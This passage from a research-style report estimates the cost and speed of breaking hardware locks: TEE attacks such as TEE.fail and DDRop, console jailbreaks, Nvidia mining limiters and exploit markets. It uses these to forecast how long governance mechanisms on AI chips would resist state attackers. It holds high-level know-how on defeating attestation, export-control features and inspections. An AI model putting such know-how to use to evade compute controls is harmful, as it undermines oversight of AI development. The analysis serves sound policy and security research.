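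| TEE.fail | October 2025 | under $1,000 | Secrecy of SGX and TDX attestation keys, and of signing keys inside SEV-SNP machines |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | TDX attestation and memory protection; it also interferes with SEV-SNP |

The BadRAM figure comes from *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025), and the figures for Battering RAM and WireTap come from The Hacker News (2025). The WireTap figure includes a logic analyser, which records digital signals. BadRAM needed only one-time access to a memory module, and Intel and AMD have since added checks against it. KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers built Battering RAM, presented that attack as evidence that the underlying hardware remained exposed after those fixes.

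TEE.fail is the clearest case of a defender's cost estimate that was far too high. Some companies that rely on TEEs had argued that such attacks needed an expensive laboratory, and Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, cite an earlier figure of about $170,000 for the equipment. As with the Xbox, that figure was the price of ready-made professional equipment. Chuang and colleagues built their own for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, and concluded that hobbyists could do the same.

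A hobbyist who could build the device might not have been able to invent the attack. The team first had to work out undocumented details of how Intel's processors arrange their memory, then modify the operating system and recognise which part of the attestation system was worth attacking. The $1,000 covers neither this work nor the server. The poster lists six authors but not the hours they worked. If each had spent three months on the project at $10,000 a month, the labour would have cost $180,000, slightly more than the equipment they avoided buying.

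*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about what its figure covers. It lists $75 for the interposer, $44 for a controller board and $40 for a small off-the-shelf computer, priced for a batch of ten, and states that the $159 total excludes research, development and assembly. Nine people from three universities and Google did that work, and De Meulemeester had already worked on BadRAM. Because the team released its designs, a later attacker can skip most of the development. This makes $159 a fair estimate of the cost of parts for a repeat attack, but a very poor estimate of the cost of the first break.

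The table is better evidence that equipment was never the main obstacle to breaking a TEE than that breaking one became cheaper over time. DDRop, in September 2026, cost a sixth as much as TEE.fail did in October 2025, but the two attacks do different things. TEE.fail reads the traffic between processor and memory, while DDRop interferes with it. Costs also did not fall steadily, since the $10 attack came before both.

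### What access costs

None of the figures in the table include the cost of gaining physical access. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) repeats a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that requires control of the operating system's kernel as well as physical access. A server's owner already has both. An outsider would have to get into the building or pay someone who works there, which could cost far more than $1,000.

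Intel points out that WireTap and Battering RAM assume direct access to the hardware. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) treats physical attacks as outside what SEV-SNP promises to stop, and AMD plans no fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) expects machines in guarded data centres to be harder to attack. These points are reasonable if the attacker is an outsider, but they don't help a customer who bought the protection to avoid having to trust the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to gain access.

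Whether an attacker has to repeat the attack depends on what they want. To read another customer's data on a different server, they have to install another interposer. But an attestation key stolen from one machine can sign false statements about other machines, so a single successful visit might be enough. Chuang and colleagues also took a key from one server that gave them the master key of a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million.

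Some attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Its equipment cost is close to zero for anyone who controls such a server, but calling it cheaper than a $10 attack would be meaningless, because almost all of its cost was skilled labour that nobody has priced.

### How certifiers score effort

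Laboratories that certify secure products can rate attacks without using money. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for such certification, evaluators look for the easiest attack they can find and give it points for five factors. These are the points in the standard's general evaluation method.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three months 10; four months 13; five months 15; six months 17; longer 19 |
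| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Access to the target | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

An attacker with "basic" potential could succeed if the total is 9 or less. Totals of 10 to 13 require "enhanced-basic" potential, 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high", and anything above 24 "beyond high". Knowledge is "critical" if only a few of the maker's employees have it. Access is "difficult" if the attacker needs at least a month with the target or at least a hundred samples of it.

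Huang's break makes a convenient example. The second column of scores is for someone who repeats it with the published results.

| Factor | First break | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | three weeks: 4 | a day: 0 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Access | his own console: 0 | own console: 0 |
| Equipment | specialised: 4 | standard: 0 |
| Total | 14, moderate | 3, basic |

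An evaluator might call the home-made board bespoke, which would raise the first total to 17 and leave the rating at moderate. The choice of when to start counting time has a larger effect. If including the work before the board brought the elapsed time to three months, that factor would score 10 instead of 4, and the break would score 20, which is rated high. The dollar cost also depends on where the count starts.

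Unlike the "$50" figure, the scores show that the attack took an expert, needed no inside information and could be carried out undisturbed at home. They also distinguish between attackers who would spend the same amount on parts. A company attacking its own server scores 0 for access, while an outsider who needs a month with somebody else's machine scores 10, which is enough by itself to take the attack out of the basic band. Smart card evaluators use a separate table that scores finding an attack and carrying it out as two stages, which is the distinction between a first break and a repeat.

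Points can't be added up across teams or compared with a budget, and two evaluators may disagree about who counts as an expert. The rating also covers only the attacks the evaluators thought of, and it goes out of date as soon as someone publishes a tool that lets a proficient person carry out an attack that used to require an expert.

### Labour and the price of an exploit

For software, RAND measured the labour more directly. Its source took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a fully working exploit, according to RAND's press summary, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017). At an assumed $1,000 a day, that is $22,000 of work. RAND concludes that a serious attacker could probably afford an exploit for almost any target.

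The 22 days exclude the search for the flaw, which may take longer. The figure also comes from a collection of finished exploits, so it leaves out flaws that somebody tried and failed to exploit, just as the $100,000 leaves out the four losing teams. But the data end in 2016, and hackers who used an AI coding agent on the Switch 2 may have needed much less labour than people did then, so older labour figures could be too high for 2026.

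RAND also found that most of an exploit's price comes from its value to the buyer and the shortage of supply, rather than from the labour. Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, advertised $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits in April 2024. In October 2025 Apple raised its top bounty, the reward for reporting a flaw to the maker, to $2 million, with bonuses that could take it past $5 million. These sums are for a chain of exploits that work together. Even if a chain needed five exploits, each taking 22 days, the labour would come to $110,000, or 5.5 percent of Apple's $2 million.

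So an attacker who does the work may spend far less than a buyer would pay, and a price is not a lower bound on cost. For example, Senator Dianne Feinstein later put the price of the FBI's purchase in the San Bernardino case at $900,000. In 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov, a researcher at Cambridge, used parts costing under $100 to show another way past the passcode limit on the same model of iPhone. His labour also had a cost, but it is very unlikely to have made up the difference.

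A price is not an upper bound on cost either. Jordy received $50,000 for one PlayStation 5 flaw, but finding it may have cost more. Hobbyists routinely spend more time than any reward would cover, and a professional can lose money on one search and recover it on the next. Someone who sells the same exploit to five customers for $100,000 each can spend $400,000 on it and still make a profit. Jordy was also refused a reward for two flaws, so their price was zero even though finding them took work.

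An advertised price may not correspond to any sale. A buyer can offer $7 million for something nobody can supply, in which case the offer reflects only how much the buyer wants it. A low bounty may mean that flaws are plentiful, or that the maker has a small budget and relies on goodwill.

If a buyer with no technical skill can reliably get an exploit for $1 million, the break costs that buyer $1 million, whatever the seller spent. An analyst should record completed sales in a separate column, with the date, the buyer and whether the sale was exclusive, and exclude them from any average of equipment or labour costs.

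## Judge whether the record applies to AI chips

Any forecast for AI chips based on this record assumes that they resemble the devices hackers have already attacked. Steil's table is a small test of how well such comparisons work. He matched the quality of each device's security with the time it took to hack, and he attributed the two exceptions, the GameCube and the PlayStation 3, to hackers' lack of interest.

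### What a dozen devices can separate

The 2010 version of the table gives an exact time for eleven devices. The table below sorts them by what the slide lists as signed or encrypted.

| Protection on the slide | Months to break | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up code or later programs, but not both | AppleTV 0.5, Wii 1, dbox2 3, DS 6, GameCube 12 | 3 |
| Both | iPad 0.03, iPhone 0.4, PSP 2, Xbox 4 | 1.2 |
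| Both, plus a hypervisor and eFuses | Xbox 360 12, PlayStation 3 48 | 30 |

Steil's correlation comes entirely from the two consoles in the bottom row. Among the other nine devices, those with more protection were broken sooner. The extra protection is very unlikely to have made them easier to break. Two of the four devices in the middle row are the iPhone and the iPad, which were new, popular and closely related, so a hacker who knew one had a head start on the other.

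The table therefore can't show the separate effects of quality, interest and era. Both devices with a hypervisor are major consoles from 2005 and 2006. The table has no hypervisor from 2001 and none in a product that few people wanted. Even if each factor had only two levels, the eleven devices would have to cover eight combinations. A common rule of thumb in survival analysis is to have about ten events per factor, which means about 30 breaks for these three.

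A longer list of devices would help only if somebody had also measured interest in breaking each one, because a lock that lasts four times as long may have attracted a quarter of the effort. Steil used low interest to explain only the two devices that fitted his pattern badly. He did not apply it to the AppleTV, a comparatively minor product that hackers broke in two weeks.

Scoring quality after the outcome is known makes the argument circular. In 2009 most experts would have given the PlayStation 3 top marks. By 2011 they knew about Sony's signing mistake, and the console's security looked careless. A commenter on *Playstation 3 Hacking* objected that the table compared "Apples" and trees, because the original Xbox failed in code that Microsoft could not update, while the Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3 failed in code that their makers could fix. The distinction is fair, but the commenter based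 it on how the consoles had been broken.

A better method is to have two people score each design from documents available at release, without knowing what happened later. This still works poorly when makers are secretive, because many details of a console's security become public only when somebody breaks it.

### Whether devices fell faster over time

Steil also remarked that recent devices "tend to get hacked more quickly". On his slide, this depends on Apple's products, which lasted two weeks, 11 days and one day. The seven consoles with known times show no trend. In order of release year, they lasted 12, 4, 6, 2, 12, 48 and 1 months.

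The later record goes against Steil's claim. The PlayStation 4, Xbox One, Switch, PlayStation 5, Xbox Series and Switch 2 all lasted more than a year before anyone fully opened them, whereas four of the seven consoles on the slide were broken within six months. The iPhone has also become harder to break since 2010. Steil attributed the supposed trend to more people taking up hacking. If more people did, manufacturers' improvements more than offset the effect, at least until 2026.

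### How people use the record to argue about AI chips

The 2024 CNAS report gives examples in a section titled "The Track Record of Similar Technology". Rohlf (2024) replied that these were good examples and singled out one counterexample, the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that has largely held up in recent years. He doubted it was a good guide to AI chips, because anyone evading export controls would invest "significantly more resources" than anyone trying to jailbreak a phone. Export controls limit which countries can buy advanced chips, so the likely attacker is a government or a company with government support.

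CNAS similarly concedes that makers do not typically design commercial versions of these features to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and it estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them. But the same report also cites the technology's wide use as evidence, giving the examples of iPhones, Google's data centres and anti-cheating checks in games. CNAS (2024) repeated those three examples in December. Wide use shows that companies can build and sell the technology at scale, but it is no evidence of how long the technology would withstand an owner who wants to defeat it.

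Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) point out in *SoK* that recent papers on detecting circuit-board tampering often cite console modchips as motivation but rarely discuss the implementation and architecture errors that were the root causes of the breaks. If consoles were broken mainly because of avoidable mistakes, their record predicts how long an AI chip's restrictions will last only if the chip's makers are about equally careless.

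Proposals for AI chips assume much stronger attackers than the hobbyists in the console record.

| Source | Assumed attacker |
|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | Three levels, from people who spend little and fear discovery to people who spend heavily and do not mind it |
| Petrie and colleagues, 2024 | States |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025 | States determined to hide violations |
| Petrie, 2025 | A secret project with $1 billion; in the ambitious version, a state |
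| Ansari, 2026 | Companies, well-funded groups and states, with a different standard for each |

The workshop report *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes CNAS's three levels in full. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. They want it to withstand attacks by states but are "still uncertain about the level of security" they can achieve. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits across the chip, each of which stops working without a current licence.

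RAND's 2024 report on such mechanisms, which Ansari quotes, says the protections on existing chips "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Certification does not yet ensure that protection either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic hardware, was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind. The proposals therefore set a goal that few devices in the record were built to meet, so whether a console was broken is weak evidence about whether a chip can meet it.

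### Where AI chips differ from consoles

Five differences could change the time to break. Some of them also affect how long a break stays secret.

| Difference | Time until an attacker succeeds | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|
| States may attack | shorter | longer |
| Each chip is worth more | shorter | longer |
| Hobbyists own few of them | longer | longer |
| Inspectors may examine them | longer | shorter |
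| The attacker needs many chips | longer, unless one flaw opens them all | shorter |

A state can pay for more hours, better equipment and methods of attack that hobbyists rarely use. Rohlf expects states to target the source code and the engineers' own devices. Criminals have already tried something similar with Nvidia. Forkast reported that in early 2022 the group Lapsus$ allegedly stole a terabyte of the company's data, then offered to sell what it claimed was a driver that removed the mining limit. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states, since a backdoor added at the factory would be in every chip from that production run.

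A state also gains nothing by publishing, so its break could stay hidden for as long as its staff keep quiet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies on some of them talking. It lists 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and argues that circumventing a chip's controls would involve still more people. If each person who knows the secret has a 0.02 percent chance of revealing it in any month, a secret known to 300 people has a 49 percent chance of lasting a year, while one known to 20 has a 95 percent chance. The paper accepts that a violator might use a small, closely watched group, and that AI could reduce the number of people needed.

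The value of each chip affects which methods are worth using. Someone who paid a few hundred dollars for a console will not spend $1,000 to unlock it, so expensive methods hardly mattered in the console record. Petrie's attacker has $1 billion and wants at least 10,000 chips, which allows up to $100,000 per chip. A method that console owners ignored as too slow or delicate could easily fit that budget.

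AI chips are much rarer than consoles. Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million of its H100 chips in 2024, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, while Nintendo had sold more than 70 million Wiis by the end of 2010. Fewer hobbyists will therefore find flaws out of curiosity and publish them. Makers could partly reverse this. CNAS proposes a public prize for finding flaws in current AI chips, and Petrie and colleagues want their design to be fully open source. An expert interviewed for the verification paper described a laboratory that does "90%" of its attack testing on open-source hardware because it is easier to study. Open designs would probably expose more flaws early, when the maker can still correct the next production run.

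The console record doesn't show how much inspection would help, since nobody visits homes to look for modchips. CNAS suggests that tamper-evident chips, which show marks if someone interferes with them, could be enough where occasional inspections are possible. If an attacker has altered 10,000 of 100,000 chips, an inspector who examines 30 at random has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. This calculation assumes that the attack leaves a visible mark and that the owner presents all the chips. Inspection offers no protection if the attack uses only software or if smugglers have moved the chips to an unknown location. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) aims to make human inspections unnecessary, which would remove this advantage and leave the lock as the only protection.

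The time to break a console's restrictions is measured up to the first machine broken. A restriction on AI chips may still be effective after one chip is broken, because training a leading model takes thousands of them. Rohlf therefore argues that the cost of an attack should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. Ansari thinks that editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is "economically implausible" even for a state. Whether it is depends on the time needed per chip. If a technician needs one working day per chip, 40 technicians could break 10,000 chips in 250 working days. If each chip takes six months in a specialised laboratory, 10,000 chips would take 5,000 laboratory-years.

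Petrie tries to make each chip hard to break by including multiple independent circuits. If a voltage glitch defeated each circuit about one time in 100, as on the Xbox One, ten circuits would all fail together once in 10²⁰ attempts. But a logical flaw in the circuit's design would be present in every copy, so the odds would no longer multiply. Petrie therefore proposes including several different designs. Ansari also doubts that the planned 40,000 transistors per circuit leave enough room for defences against glitches and for measures that hide the circuit's power use.

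An attacker might not need to defeat every chip either. O'Gara and colleagues describe how an attacker could get around a limit on the number of connected chips by compromising a few devices that pass data between separate clusters. If ten of 100,000 chips were altered, an inspector who examined 30 would have a 0.3 percent chance of finding an altered one.

Attackers can also avoid restricted chips. Nvidia's mining limit applied only to newly made cards, so miners could keep using older ones (Slashdot, *Nvidia is Nerfing New RTX 3080 and 3070 Cards*). O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are already making chips without governance features in growing numbers. While those chips remain useful, attackers have less reason to break the restricted ones, much as Other OS may have given hackers less reason to break the PlayStation 3. A restriction that survives its first few years under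 these conditions may not have faced a serious attack.

### Break rates as AI takes over reverse engineering

Most of the record comes from a time when people had to work out by hand what a program did. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reports that by October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs. Volunteer teams used to need years to do this for one game. On 15 October the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

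Understanding a device's code is an early step in many breaks. An AI system could now explain much of the PlayStation 3 hypervisor code that people copied in 2010 but could not use. AI has already helped with actual breaks, including the PlayStation 5 hypervisor flaw that Jordy reported and the Switch 2 jailbreak.

Rebuilding a game is an unusually good task for AI because a computer can check the result against the original, as TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains. Some attacks on locked devices can also be checked automatically, since an exploit either runs or fails. Other attacks need something AI cannot supply by itself, such as a decrypted copy of the firmware or a laboratory that can expose the layers of a chip.

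AI's effect on how long a lock lasts therefore depends on which part of the lock is weakest. Suppose a lock has a break rate of 0.10 a year, so it lasts ten years on average. Suppose also, using invented multipliers, that AI makes software breaks five times as frequent and physical breaks 1.5 times as frequent.

| Source of the original break rate | New break rate, per year | Average life |
|---|---|---|
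| 80% software, 20% physical | 0.43 | 2.3 years |
| 20% software, 80% physical | 0.22 | 4.5 years |

O'Gara and colleagues report that electron microscopes and focused ion beams, which can alter a finished chip, are getting cheaper, and that machine learning has improved attacks that infer secrets from power use or other signals. But smaller features and more layers of metal make it harder for attackers to find the right spot on a modern chip.

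Makers can also use AI to find flaws, and a flaw they fix before production never reaches the device. This matters most for a boot ROM. Only new chips can benefit, so a forecast for a chip designed in 2027 should assume better tools for both the maker and the attacker, while a forecast for a chip sold in 2022 should assume better tools mainly for the attacker.

Times measured from release do not yet show the change clearly. The Switch 2 lasted almost 17 months and the original Switch lasted 14, even though hackers had AI for the newer console. The Switch 2's security was probably better, and the AI tools of 2025 were weaker than those that later helped to break it. An analyst could measure from when good enough tools appeared, but that would mean choosing a start date after seeing the result.

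### Three reference groups, three forecasts

A forecaster usually starts from a reference group, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their outcomes suggest what to expect. Games consoles, Nvidia's limits on its own graphics chips, and server TEEs are plausible reference groups for AI chips.

The console group's 13 machines are the seven on Steil's slide with known times and the six later ones named above. Without the three shortest and three longest times, the range is from 6 months to at most 48 months. The upper end could be as low as 14 months, because this report has no exact dates for the PlayStation 4, PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series.

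Nvidia's group has three cases. The company undid its first mining limiter by mistake after 18 days, and miners took about 11 months to defeat the limiter on the models added in May 2021. The hidden memory of the CMP 170HX mining card stayed locked for about five years, until software opened much of it in 2026. False reports are a particular danger in this group. A story spread widely in March 2021 that Chinese miners had defeated the first limiter, but none of the miners and pool operators The Block interviewed for *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* had seen a working method.

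The TEE group has two cases, each timed from release to the first attack on attestation in the earlier table of TEE attacks. AMD's SEV-SNP went on sale in March 2021, and BadRAM defeated its attestation 45 months later, in December 2024. Intel's TDX was released in January 2023, and TEE.fail defeated its attestation 33 months later. Both times could be shorter if other published attacks were counted as breaks.

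| Reference group | Range | Unbroken after two years | Unbroken after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consoles | 6 to 48 months | 2 to 5 of 13 | 1 to 3 of 13 |
| Nvidia's limits | 18 days to about 5 years | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Server TEEs | 33 to 45 months | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The TEEs are the most encouraging group for someone who needs a restriction to last two years, but the least encouraging for someone who needs four. How the cases are grouped matters just as much. If the Nvidia group covered only mining limiters, it would exclude the five-year case, and nothing left in the group would have lasted even one year.

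People can also disagree about the same group. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argues that the technology is "maturing just in time". The security blog Unmitigated Risk instead describes a vulnerability record that "grows every year" and hardware with "a demonstrated shelf life". The growing record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a running total of published flaws can only grow. The number of new flaws per product each year would be better evidence.

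Each group resembles AI chips in a different way. Console owners wanted to defeat the lock, but consoles were cheap and mostly in private homes. Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips, and owners stood to gain money by breaking its limits, but it built those limits to divide a market and did not expect governments to try to break them. TEEs run in data centres, often on the same machines as AI chips, but academics carried out the attacks in the table and had strong reasons to publish.

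Adjusting for differences between attackers can change a forecast as much as the choice of comparison group. If a state tripled the effort against a TEE, and the break rate rose in proportion, the time to break it would fall from 33 to 45 months to 11 to 15, well within the range for consoles. Having to break 10,000 chips instead of one could add a year or more if the method was physical, but almost no time if it was software. A forecaster should fix the groups, the adjustments and the number of chips before looking up any dates, then publish the result for every group. Nvidia's limits are probably the closest match for a company trying to avoid licence fees. None of the three groups is a close match for a state with its own chip laboratory, because no device in them is publicly known to have faced such an attacker.
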